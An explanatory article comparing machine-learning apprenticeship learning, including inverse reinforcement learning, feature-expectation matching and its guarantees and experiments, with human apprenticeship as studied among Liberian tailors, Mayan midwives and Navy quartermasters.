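# Apprenticeship learning in machine learning compared with human apprenticeship

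## What does "apprenticeship" mean to machine-learning researchers and to everyone else?

Apprenticeship learning is a family of machine-learning techniques in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Researchers borrowed the name from human apprenticeship, the old arrangement in which someone learns a trade by working in it for years under people who already practise it. In both, the learner learns from somebody competent and nobody has to write out the rules of the job first, but they differ in most other respects.

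A tailor's apprentice spends the working day in the shop. The apprentice starts with small jobs on clothes that customers will wear, and takes on bigger ones as the work improves. If a seam runs crooked, the tailor points it out and the apprentice unpicks it. After years of this, the other tailors either accept the apprentice as one of them or don't.

In machine learning, an apprenticeship can be very brief. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004), both computer scientists at Stanford University, gave a program two minutes of recorded driving. One of them drove a car in a highway simulation while the computer took ten samples a second, 1,200 in all. The program used these samples to compute a way of driving that resembled the recording. Nobody supervised the program or told it when it was too close to the car in front, and it had no community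 of drivers to join.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Explaining what the program did with its two minutes requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by collecting a score. At every moment the program is in a *situation* (researchers usually say "state") and has to choose an *action*. Abbeel and Ng's program registered which lane the car was in, counting the verge on either side as a lane, and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. It had five actions: steer to one of three lanes, or drive off the road to the left or the right. The car moved at a fixed speed, faster than all the other cars, so leaving the road was sometimes the only way to avoid a crash.

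A *policy* is a rule that says what to do in each situation. Let a policy run and it produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of situations and actions from start to finish. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory in which the one acting is an expert. The score comes from a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation a number saying how good it is. What counts is the total over the whole trajectory, and the usual practice is to *discount*, which means counting later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is

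R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where s₀ is the situation at the start, s₁ the next one, and so on. Traffic involves chance, so the same policy can produce many different trajectories, and the *value* of a policy is the average of this total over all of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given and looks for the policy with the highest value.

A hypothetical example shows how the better policy depends on the reward function. Suppose each moment in the right-hand lane earns 1 point, a crash loses 100, everything else scores 0, and γ is 0.9. The program is approaching a slow car in the right-hand lane and must either change lanes now or stay. Staying brings ten good moments and then a crash. After discounting, the ten moments are worth about 6.5 points and the crash about −35, so changing lanes is better. If a crash lost only 10 points, its discounted value would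 be about −3.5. The total for staying would then be positive, and the better policy would be to stay in the lane and crash.

Someone has to choose the numbers in a reward function. Abbeel and Ng list what a driver trades off: keeping a safe following distance, staying clear of the kerb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly preferring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. Although both can drive, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward function for driving well. They suggest in a footnote that the true one may be "personal happiness", but a program needs a reward it can calculate from the positions of the cars. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust the numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right.

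Demonstrations offer a way round this. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of using them, with the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, such as turning right at a particular junction. It infers no reward function, and it can fail at a junction the expert never visited. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would make the expert's routes good ones, perhaps one that favours high speed limits and few stop signs. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that suits this reward function, and the robot can choose sensible roads in a district where the expert never drove.

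The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the contrast as one between "how" an expert does a task and "why". A reward function is meant to capture the "why", but one that fits the expert's behaviour may not be the expert's own, because many reward functions fit any given set of routes. One of them is the useless function that scores every situation zero, which makes all routes equally good.

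### The learning apprentice of 1985

Artificial intelligence researchers used the word "apprentice" well before anyone had posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. In the 1980s, programs that gave expert advice needed a large stock of expert knowledge, and collecting it was the slow part of building them. Mitchell, Mahadevan and Steinberg (1985) proposed in *LEAP* that a program could collect knowledge while people used it. They defined "learning apprentice systems" as interactive consultants that acquire new knowledge by observing and analysing the steps their users contribute during normal work. LEAP was meant to advise engineers who design integrated circuits.

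An engineer has a small piece of circuit to design, say one whose output should be on when at least one of the inputs a and b is on and at least one of c and d is on. The program suggests designs from the rules it already has. The engineer can accept a suggestion, or override the program and draw something else. In LEAP's example the engineer uses NOR gates, components whose output is on only when both inputs are off. One NOR gate takes a and b, another takes c and d, and a third takes the outputs of those two. The program then checks the engineer's design against the specification, using the algebra of logic:

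(a or b) and (c or d) = nor(nor(a, b), nor(c, d))

The check confirms that the circuit works and shows which facts about the case the design depends on. The design does not depend on where the four signals come from, so the program can store a general rule that three NOR gates will implement any "and" of two "or"s, and suggest that design the next time such a specification turns up. A single override is enough as a training example because the program already has the logic of circuits and can derive why the engineer's answer is right. A program that had only finished circuits to learn from would need many more examples.

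Mitchell and colleagues described LEAP while it was still under development, so their paper is better evidence of what they meant by an apprentice than of how well one performs. A tailor would have found their meaning partly familiar. The program was to learn on the job, from circuits that somebody needed. It was also to learn from *correction*, meaning the expert's response to what the learner had done. The program proposed a design, and the engineer rejected it and drew a better one.

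The program resembles a human apprentice only in part. The engineer overrides it to get a circuit built and need not intend to teach it, and few human apprentices start out by advising the master. But the design did have learner and expert work on the same task. Outside the laboratory, a secretary began using a calendar program of the same general kind in June 1991. It kept learning from its user while it helped to arrange meetings.

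### The definition of 2004

By 2000 the word had appeared in a different line of research. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) named two uses for a reward function inferred from behaviour: "apprenticeship learning to acquire skilled behavior" and finding out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They treated apprenticeship as a purpose and inverse reinforcement learning as a means to it.

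Four years later, Abbeel and Ng defined apprenticeship learning as "the task of learning from an expert", which they said was also called "learning by watching", "imitation learning" and "learning from demonstration". The definition is broad. Most of the earlier work they include under it is behavioural cloning, and their own algorithm is one way of doing the task, as the "via" in their title suggests. The algorithm estimates a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, finds a policy that does well by that function, and repeats until the policy performs about as well as the expert.

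Abbeel and Ng justified apprenticeship learning by comparing it to how people teach. They wrote that when we teach a young adult to drive, we do not tell them what the reward function is, since it is "much easier and more natural" to demonstrate driving and have them learn from that. This is hard to dispute as a remark about reward functions, since driving instructors do not give learners numerical weights for kerbs and pedestrians.

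Abbeel and Ng's description of learning to drive leaves out most of the lesson. The learner sits in the driver's seat while the instructor sits alongside, talking and occasionally reaching for the wheel. Learners have already spent years watching from the passenger seat, and nobody considers that sufficient. Abbeel and Ng were comparing two ways of conveying what good driving is, stating it and showing it, and of those two, showing works better. Their comparison does not include letting the learner try and then responding to the attempt.

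In the driving experiment, the expert's part is over before the learning starts. The expert drives for two minutes only to record a demonstration, so the expert and the program share no work. Nobody responds to the program's own driving while it is still learning. At the end, a person looks over the policies that the algorithm has produced and picks an acceptable one. This judgement is the closest thing to a master's verdict, and it affects the result, but the program learns nothing from it.

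The 2004 sense of "apprentice" lacked the shared work and correction that the 1985 sense included. Researchers most likely took the word from ordinary English more than once and kept a different part of its meaning each time, rather than deliberately dropping these two parts. Abbeel and Ng do not cite LEAP, and the two projects faced different problems. Mitchell and colleagues wanted to fill a knowledge base with less effort, whereas Abbeel and Ng wanted to spare engineers the job of writing reward functions. A fixed set of recordings is convenient for that job because it lets researchers prove how much demonstration a program needs.

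### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Since the 2004 paper, "apprenticeship learning" has had two meanings. It can refer broadly to any learning from demonstrations, or narrowly to matching an expert's performance through inverse reinforcement learning.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis take "apprenticeship learning" in the loose sense. They list it, along with "learning from demonstration", as another name for the framework they call imitation learning, a name they chose because it is the most widely used. They avoid calling the expert a "teacher" and the learner a "student" because those words are already used in knowledge distillation, a technique in which one neural network trains on the full range of probabilities that another network assigns to the possible answers. The expert need not be a person. When no human expert is available, it is typically an algorithm, often a slow one that uses a lot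 of memory, and the goal is to train a compact network that does the same job faster.

In its loose sense, apprenticeship learning includes methods that use correction. Gammelli and colleagues describe a procedure in which the robot acts on its own policy, the expert marks the right action for each situation the robot got into, and the robot retrains with these corrections added to its data. Some machine apprentices in the loose sense therefore do learn from their own mistakes, although the 2004 algorithm does not.

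In their chapter on imitation learning, Gammelli and colleagues use "apprenticeship learning" only for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, not for the procedure described above. They treat that algorithm as one of three popular methods of inverse reinforcement learning. The title of *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also pairs the two terms.

Both senses can occur within a few lines of each other. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, a doctoral dissertation on tutoring software and hospital treatment, Islam (2026) introduces apprenticeship learning as inferring the reward function that best explains an expert's behaviour. In the next paragraph, Islam counts behavioural cloning among its early forms, although behavioural cloning infers no reward function. Islam also writes of "recovering the underlying reward structure",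 a common summary of the field but a stronger claim than Abbeel and Ng made. They acknowledge in their abstract that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but they guarantee performance close to the expert's.

Islam does call the learning program "the apprentice", but it is less like a workshop apprentice than the driving program was. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed a working model of the road to try out its policies. Experiments on pupils and patients are costly and raise ethical objections, so Islam's methods are strictly offline, meaning that they learn from existing logs without trying anything out.

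The experts in the tutoring studies were students. For one study, Islam selected 53 records of undergraduates who had chosen how to tackle each probability problem (solve it alone, study a worked example, or build the solution together with the software) and had learned well. A later policy, trained on the choices of 244 students, was used in a real course with 104 undergraduates. They made their own choices, and the program stepped in only when a choice differed from the policy's. The apprentice was therefore overriding students like those it had learned from, whereas in LEAP the expert overrode the apprentice and the apprentice learned from the correction.

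## How does an apprenticeship-learning algorithm work?

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm rests on an assumption about what the expert's reward function looks like. The designer first lists whatever might matter in the task, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car. Researchers call these *features*, and each one turns a situation into a number between 0 and 1. The assumption is that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features:

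R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in situation s, and w is the list of weights. A positive weight means that more of the feature is better, and a negative weight means that less is better. The designer supplies φ but does not know w. This seems sensible, since naming the features that matter in driving is much easier than choosing their weights.

A weighted sum can express any reward function if every combination of situation and action has its own feature, so the assumption is less restrictive than it looks. However, this makes the list of features very long, and according to the theory, a longer list requires more demonstrations.

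### Matching totals instead of finding weights

With a weighted sum, the order of adding up makes no difference. One way to get the value of a policy is to work out the reward at each moment and add up the rewards. Another is to add up each feature over the whole trajectory and apply the weights once, at the end. A policy's *feature expectations*, μ, are these feature totals, discounted like rewards and averaged over many runs:

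μ(π) = average of [φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

value of π = w·μ(π)

Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. Policies with nearly the same feature expectations have nearly the same value. If μE stands for the expert's feature expectations, and the distance between μ(π) and μE is at most ε, then

|w·μ(π) − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μE‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

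The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the sum of the term-by-term products of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their lengths as vectors. The second step uses the convention that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, so the length of w is also at most 1.

If two shoppers fill their baskets with nearly the same amount of everything, their bills will be nearly the same at any shop, as long as no price is extreme. The second shopper can therefore match the first one's bill without seeing a price. The program treats the expert's driving in the same way. It estimates μE by averaging over the demonstrations, then looks for a policy with nearly the same totals, without needing the true w.

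### The loop

Finding such a policy takes some ingenuity, because reinforcement learning finds a good policy for a reward function and not for a target list of totals. The algorithm gets round this by making up one reward function after another:

1. Take any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, measured against the closest rival.
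3. If that margin is ε or less, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning. The weights are a guess at what the expert is trying to achieve, given that none of the earlier policies achieves it. The calculation is the same as in a support vector machine, a standard classification method that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Here, one group contains only the expert and the other contains the earlier policies.

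In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the loop as a game between two programs. One learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the imitator's, and the other learns to produce behaviour that the first cannot tell from the expert's. Step 2 compares the expert with every earlier policy, not only the latest, because two programs that each adapt only to the other's latest version can cycle indefinitely.

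When the loop stops, the collection contains, for any permitted weights, at least one policy that does as well as the expert to within ε. Which policy that is depends on the true weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. A person can pick one of the policies, and with k features never needs to examine more than k + 1 of them. Alternatively, the program can mix policies by choosing one at random before each drive and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, so with the right probabilities the mixture comes within ε of the expert.

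### Three rounds by hand

Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the *projection method*, which a reader can work through with a pocket calculator. It keeps track of the closest point to μE that the program has reached so far and uses the difference between that point and μE as the next weights.

An invented example has two features, time in the right-hand lane and time in collision, both scaled from 0 to 1. The expert's feature expectations are (0.8, 0.1). The program starts with an arbitrary policy whose feature expectations are (0.3, 0.5). Subtracting the program's values from the expert's gives the weights (0.5, −0.4), and the distance between the two sets of expectations is √(0.5² + 0.4²), or about 0.64. So far, the weights seem to describe the expert fairly well, as someone who prefers the right-hand lane and avoids collisions.

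Suppose the best policy for these weights gives (1.0, 0.2). It scores 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.42 on the made-up reward, while the expert scores 0.36. The program has overshot by never leaving the right-hand lane, even when staying there means hitting somebody.

The program now draws a line between its two policies and finds the point on it nearest to the expert. That point lies 81% of the way along, at about (0.87, 0.26). A car could reach it by following the new policy on 81% of its drives and the old one on the rest. The remaining gap gives new weights of about (−0.07, −0.16), and the distance to the expert has fallen to 0.17.

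The weight on the right-hand lane has turned negative, although the expert is the same driver and spends 80% of their time in that lane. The weights measure the difference between the expert and the program's current mixture, which spends slightly too much time in the right-hand lane and far too much in collision. The program uses them to find the next policy, and the negative weight doesn't mean that the driver dislikes the lane.

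If the next policy stays on the verge, it gives (0, 0). The distance falls to 0.13, the new weights are about (0.04, −0.13), and the lane weight is positive again. The mixture now consists of 71% drives that hold the right-hand lane regardless, 17% drives by the arbitrary starting policy and 12% drives along the verge. None of these needs to resemble the expert's driving, because the program is matching averages, and a mixture can match an average even if none of its members does.

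### What the theorems guarantee

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends. The number of rounds it needs is at most of the order of

k / ((1−γ)²ε²) × log(k / ((1−γ)ε))

so it grows only slightly faster than the number of features. They also proved how many demonstrations are enough. If the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program ends up with a policy whose value is no more than ε below the expert's. This holds for any true reward that is a weighted sum of the features.

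With 15 features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 19,000 demonstrations. The driving experiment also had 15 features but used only one demonstration, so the theorem does not guarantee its result. One demonstration could still be enough, because the formula gives a number that is always sufficient, which may be more than the minimum needed. The two minutes of driving in changing traffic also included many separate encounters with other cars, which probably helped.

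Neither theorem covers the weights, since the guarantee depends only on matching the feature expectations. In the textbook by Gammelli and colleagues, the algorithm returns its last weights together with a policy. The hand calculation shows why it would be a mistake to take those weights for the expert's, as a reader easily could.

The guarantee also depends on the list of features. If the true reward includes something that no feature records, the program can fall short of the expert by an amount proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. For example, if the expert slows down near schools but no feature records schools, the program could match the expert's total on every feature and still drive past a school at full speed. The guarantee also covers only the average over drives on the same roads, so it allows an occasional terrible drive and does not extend to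 a different city.

### The gridworld and the five drivers

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on a grid of 128 by 128 squares. The program could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves sent it somewhere random. They divided the grid into 64 blocks and gave the program one feature per block. Only about a tenth of the blocks carried any reward, and the program was not given their locations. Because Abbeel and Ng had set the rewards themselves, they could use them to measure how well the program performed.

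After only a few demonstrations, the program performed nearly as well as the expert. A simpler method, which copied the expert's move in squares the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Two other methods learned a single rule for choosing moves in each block, which was too crude to match the expert. The program probably needed fewer demonstrations than the copying method because it had to learn only 64 reward weights, rather than a move for each of the grid's 16,384 squares. Telling the program which blocks mattered reduced the number of demonstrations further. The test favoured the program, though, because the reward really was a weighted sum of the features.

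In the driving simulation there was no true reward to measure against. The two-minute demonstrations came in five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous, and the question was whether the program could pick up each one. The "nice" driver avoided collisions above all and preferred lanes further to the right. The "nasty" driver hit as many cars as possible. These are the figures that Abbeel and Ng report for collisions:

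| Driving style | Expert's time in collision | Program's time in collision | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Right verge, returning to the road to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

The program copied the nasty driver as readily as the nice one, and hit other cars slightly more often than the nasty driver did. The algorithm still worked correctly, because its only standard of good driving is the demonstration. Whoever gave the demonstration counts as the "expert", and performing as well as the nasty driver means crashing often.

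Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, though they repeat that their theory does not guarantee any of them. The signs of the weights fit the first four driving styles, but not the style of the driver in the middle lane. This driver ignored other cars and hit them only because they were in the way, yet the program gave collisions a slightly positive weight, which would mean the driver preferred to crash.

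In the driving experiment, the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each style, and a person who knew which style the program was supposed to have learned chose the final policy from all the candidates. The match may therefore look better than the algorithm alone would have made it. The mixing procedure could have replaced the person, but the experiment did not use it.

### Copied quirks, and a ceiling on performance

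Christiano concludes that because the algorithm matches the expert's totals, it will never do better than the expert and will reproduce every quirk that a weighted sum of the features can detect. For example, the nice driver spent 13% of the time in the left-hand lane, the least preferred of the three, and the program spent 9% of its time there. Traffic may have forced the driver over, or the driver may have been slow to move back, but the algorithm tries to match the behavior in either case.

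The ceiling applies only to a policy or mixture that matches the expert's totals. The collection as a whole can contain a better policy. In the hand calculation, for example, the second policy would outscore the expert if the true weights were (0.5, −0.4). But only somebody with an independent idea of good driving could identify it.

Christiano also describes how the algorithm can do much worse than the expert. Suppose that a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star and the program is unable to learn how. Collecting stars then becomes what most reliably distinguishes the human from the program, so the weights reward it. The program keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, even though it might have been able to match the human's score by other means. Abbeel and Ng's proof excludes this case by assuming that the reinforcement learning step finds the best policy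 or nearly the best. As a remedy, Christiano suggests that the human look at the weights, stop collecting stars and record a new demonstration, so that the expert adapts to the learner's limits.

In the post, Christiano compares the 2004 algorithm with a similar proposal of his own. He argues that imitation need not be limited to human-level performance, because the expert giving the demonstration can use AI systems too. His main worry is that imitating somebody is often harder than achieving the same goal in one's own way.

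Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, had found a way to remove the ceiling. They point out that the 2004 bound has two sides: the apprentice does almost as well as the expert, and also almost as badly. Their own version is a game between the apprentice, who chooses a policy, and an opponent, who chooses the weights so as to make the apprentice look as bad as possible beside the expert. The apprentice wants the policy that does best against the worst weights:

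maximise over policies, the minimum over weights, of w·μ(policy) − w·μE

The opponent may not use negative weights, which means the designer has to define every feature so that more of it is better, for instance by measuring time without a collision instead of time in a collision. Because of this restriction, a policy that beats the expert on every feature is better whatever the weights are, and the apprentice can choose it. If no such policy exists, the apprentice can still do at least as well as the expert.

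The algorithm starts with equal weights on all features and repeatedly finds the best policy for the current weights. After each round, it shifts weight towards the features on which that policy compares worst with the expert. At the end, it mixes all the policies in equal parts. The number of rounds grows with log k, where k is the number of features, rather than with k log k as in the 2004 bound.

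Syed and Schapire tried both methods on a highway simulation with three features, for speed, collisions and leaving the road. A "fast" expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions a second. The 2004 method copied this exactly, while theirs drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions a second. A "bad" expert drove slowly, aimed at other cars and left the road whenever possible. The 2004 method reproduced all of this, including the 2.23 collisions a second, while theirs drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

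That large improvement came from telling the program in advance that collisions were bad and speed was good, not from the demonstration. When Syed and Schapire ran their method with no expert, the program again drove at medium speed without collisions, as it had with the bad expert. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include it in both forms, but Syed and Schapire show that doing so for every feature brings the ceiling back, and the program goes back to mimicking the expert.

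### Maximum entropy and adversarial imitation

Later work mostly kept the idea of matching and changed what surrounds it. One complaint about the 2004 algorithm was that many different mixtures match the same totals and it has no principle for choosing between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the most non-committal one. *Entropy* measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. Among all the ways of distributing probability over routes that match the expert's totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, which has no preferences beyond those the totals require. It turns out to have a simple form:

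probability of a route ∝ exp(w·f)

where f is the list of feature totals along the route. Equally good routes are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially more likely. Suppose there are three equally good routes to a destination and two of them share their first road. This model gives each a third. A model that chooses one junction at a time would give the separate route a half and the other two a quarter each, for no reason except where the roads fork.

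To find the weights, the program compares the expert's feature totals with those the model predicts. It raises a feature's weight if the expert's total is higher than predicted and lowers it if the total is lower. It stops when the totals match, so the 2004 guarantee also applies to this method. The result is a single, partly random policy instead of a mixture of policies.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS units recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. On trips the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took. The figure was 72.4% for predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for *maximum margin planning*, a 2006 method that requires a wider margin over policies less like the expert's and allows some violations. The gains are modest, and predicting what drivers will do is a somewhat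 different aim from driving as well as they do.

All these methods still needed someone to list the features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the 2004 algorithm as one of the early methods that relied on hand-picked features, and instead uses a neural network for the reward function. The following year, Ho and Ermon introduced *generative adversarial imitation learning*. One network produces behaviour, a second learns to distinguish it from the expert's, and the second network's output serves as the reward for the first. This resembles the game Christiano sees in the 2004 loop, with networks replacing the policy search and the weighted sum.

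Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, give a general formula that makes it easier to see what these algorithms have in common. The apprentice looks for the policy with the smallest shortfall against the expert when an opponent picks the reward function from a permitted set. The apprentice has to match the expert if the opponent can choose weights of either sign, but may outperform the expert if the weights cannot be negative. Ho and Ermon allow a much more general class of reward functions, which removes the need for a list of features, but the resulting problem lacks the mathematical structure that makes the simpler versions easy to analyse. Junca and Leiva say this is why theory about it has been limited.

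### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Junca and Leiva propose a method for learning from experts who make mistakes. They ask the designer for a rough guess at the whole reward function, whereas Syed and Schapire ask for the sign of each feature. Their method penalises reward functions that stray far from the guess, and they prove how quickly it converges. If the penalty is zero, the problem becomes ordinary apprenticeship learning.

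*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measures the apprentice against the best possible policy rather than the expert's. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the program stops when there is at least a 1 − δ probability that its policy is within ε of the best one. This is feasible because the method assumes that the expert is noisy in a known way, usually choosing good actions and occasionally poor ones. The program can therefore infer the expert's goal without copying the mistakes, so it can outperform the expert.

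The program also chooses the situations in which it requests a demonstration. It picks those where the answer should reveal most about its own possible errors, which may not be those where it has the least information about the reward. Once it is clear that one action is worse than another, finding out how much worse will not improve the policy. On a grid of 100 squares, the best version of the method had an error-free policy after 50 requests, each for a single action. The proved upper limit on the number of requests is more than a trillion for a grid of that size with four possible moves, a discount factor of 0.9 and the same tolerances.

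When the reward is a weighted sum of features, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the error of maximum-entropy methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. The error is the mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the program's. Earlier theory gave a rate of 1/√n. Under the new rate, cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. The expert need not be optimal for any weighted sum of the features, in which case the program approaches the best imitation that the features allow.

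They also bound the error in the weights, which Abbeel and Ng did not attempt. This bound requires that different weights always lead to different behaviour, and it applies to the difference between the program's weights and the expert's own only if the expert behaves according to the model.

Two other papers from 2026 extend the theory. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* establishes fast rates for adversarial imitation. *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* relates feature matching to verbal criticism of actions. If the criticisms that fit the program's actions are close to those that fit the expert's, the features must also be close, provided the wording reflects every difference that matters to the reward. The proof assumes, as in 2004, that value is linear in the features.

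Inferring a reward function requires more than behavioural cloning does, since the program needs a model of its environment or a chance to practise in it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour find that whether this brings a better guarantee depends on the task, because behavioural cloning can also achieve a rate of 1/n. Leaving aside how much computation each method needs, they recommend inferring a reward when a few features can express the expert's goal but the resulting behaviour is hard to describe directly. Driving in traffic is plausibly such a task. They recommend cloning when the behaviour follows a simple rule and no reward built from the available features would produce it.

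## How do human apprentices learn a trade and its standards?

Human apprenticeship has no inventor and no written procedure. Descriptions of it come from anthropologists, who have spent months in workshops, and from historians, who have read contracts and guild records. Their accounts vary widely, from apprentices who learned to do everything their masters could do to apprentices who spent years wrapping meat by machine.

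### The tailors of Monrovia

Between 1973 and 1978, the anthropologist Jean Lave studied tailors in Monrovia, Liberia. About 250 masters and apprentices from the Vai and Gola peoples worked in Tailors' Alley. As Lave recalls in *Teaching, as Learning, in Practice* (1996), they mostly made ready-to-wear trousers, a pair or two at a time, on foot-powered sewing machines. Many masters took a new apprentice every few years, so the apprentices in a shop were at different stages and could do different jobs.

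The tailoring apprenticeship took five years on average. *Situated Learning* (Lave and Wenger, 1991) reports from Lave's field research that apprentices first learned to sew by hand, use the machine and press clothes. They then learned to make whole garments, starting with hats and children's drawers and ending with a formal outfit, the "Higher Heights" suit.

For each new garment, apprentices learned the steps of production in reverse. They began by finishing garments that somebody else had cut and sewn, doing tasks such as sewing on buttons and hemming cuffs. Next they learned to sew the pieces together, and finally to cut the cloth. Lave thought the order itself taught them something. After finishing many pairs of trousers, apprentices knew roughly how trousers go together, and sewing the pieces together let them see why the tailor cut them in those shapes. The order also kept serious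 failures rare.

Lave doesn't say how much a spoiled garment cost, but the tailors' finances allow a rough estimate. They used the profits of one day's sales to buy materials for the next few pairs of trousers. An apprentice can unpick a bad hem, but a bad cut may ruin the cloth, and replacing it could take a good part of a day's profit, so it made sense to keep beginners from cutting.

In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (1991), Lave writes that apprenticeships in several parts of the world usually involve no external tests and little praise or blame, because the learner and others can see progress in the work itself. Tailors often checked sums together. In *What's Special about Experiments as Contexts for Thinking* (1980), Lave describes tailors who passed a sum to a colleague so that they could keep talking to a customer. Often two or more of them worked out the same sum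 in parallel, partly for reassurance.

Ceremonies marked the start and end of an apprenticeship, so apprentices became tailors at a definite point, though many could probably do most of the work well before then. In one shop, a man ordered a set of burial clothes, which none of the tailors there had made before. The job was easy because the clothes were simple and very loose, and nobody would measure the body. Lave reports that several apprentices were available and skilled enough, but nobody thought of asking them. The most experienced masters discussed the order and chose one of themselves.

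How much the masters taught is harder to establish. Lave came to see them mainly as examples of what the apprentices were becoming, and argues that people can learn a trade without anyone setting out to teach it. Her early reports mention some teaching, however. In *Tailor-made Experiments and Evaluating the Intellectual Consequences of Apprenticeship Training*, Lave (1977) reports that apprentices learned arithmetic when somebody taught them to use a measuring tape. The tailors also challenged one another to guess the waist size of a pair of trousers by eye, which must have been good practice even if nobody thought of it as a lesson.

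At least 85% of those who started an apprenticeship finished it and went on working as tailors. Lave writes openly that she admired the system, which she found benign, cheap and enormously effective, and her admiration may have influenced her account. The conditions were also unusually favourable. The shops were small, so everyone could watch everyone else, and no master could afford to take on two beginners at once, which limited how much masters could gain from beginners' labour.

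### Legitimate peripheral participation

Lave and Wenger developed a general theory of learning from cases like this one. They call a group of people who share a line of work and its standards a *community of practice*. Newcomers learn by what they call *legitimate peripheral participation*. A newcomer participates by doing some of the community's real work, such as hemming the cuffs of trousers that somebody will wear. This participation is peripheral because the newcomer's role is limited at first, and legitimate because the members accept that the newcomer belongs there. The role grows over time until the newcomer becomes an old-timer.

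Lave and Wenger meant the phrase as a way of looking at any kind of learning, including learning in schools. Brown and Duguid (1996) point out in *Stolen Knowledge* that it is not a scholarly synonym for apprenticeship. Lave and Wenger's book describes four cases besides the tailors, and not all of them involve people who would usually be called apprentices.

The anthropologist Brigitte Jordan studied Mayan midwives in Yucatán, Mexico. A girl who becomes a midwife usually has a mother or grandmother who is one. As a small child she may sit in the corner during a massage and hear stories about difficult births. Later she carries messages and fetches supplies. After she has had a child herself, she may come along to a birth and support the woman in labour, as other women once supported her. If she decides to become a midwife, she pays closer attention but rarely asks questions, and her mentor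 thinks of her mainly as useful help. She takes over the routine and tedious jobs first and the birth of the placenta last, which in Yucatán is the most significant part of a birth.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins watched United States Navy quartermasters learn to plot a ship's position. When the ship enters a harbour, this takes a team of six. Some read the instruments and pass the numbers along, and others combine the numbers on a chart. Novices start at the instruments and move through the positions towards the chart. The people at the chart have therefore done the jobs of everyone who sends them numbers, which makes it easier for the team to notice a mistake and find its source.

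At sea, one quartermaster can do the whole job. After several months' experience, a novice may stand this watch with a more experienced colleague close by, who monitors the work and can help or take over, much as a driving instructor does. Two senior quartermasters told Hutchins they preferred recruits who had not been to a specialist school, because they would not have to break those recruits of bad habits.

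Alcoholics Anonymous is a less obvious case of apprenticeship, since it doesn't teach a trade. Its members learn to stop drinking and to see themselves as "non-drinking alcoholics". A newcomer's first contribution may be to pick up a white chip at the end of a meeting, which signals an intention not to drink for the next 24 hours. Old-timers tell polished stories of their lives as alcoholics, some an hour long, and newcomers gradually learn to tell their own stories in the same way.

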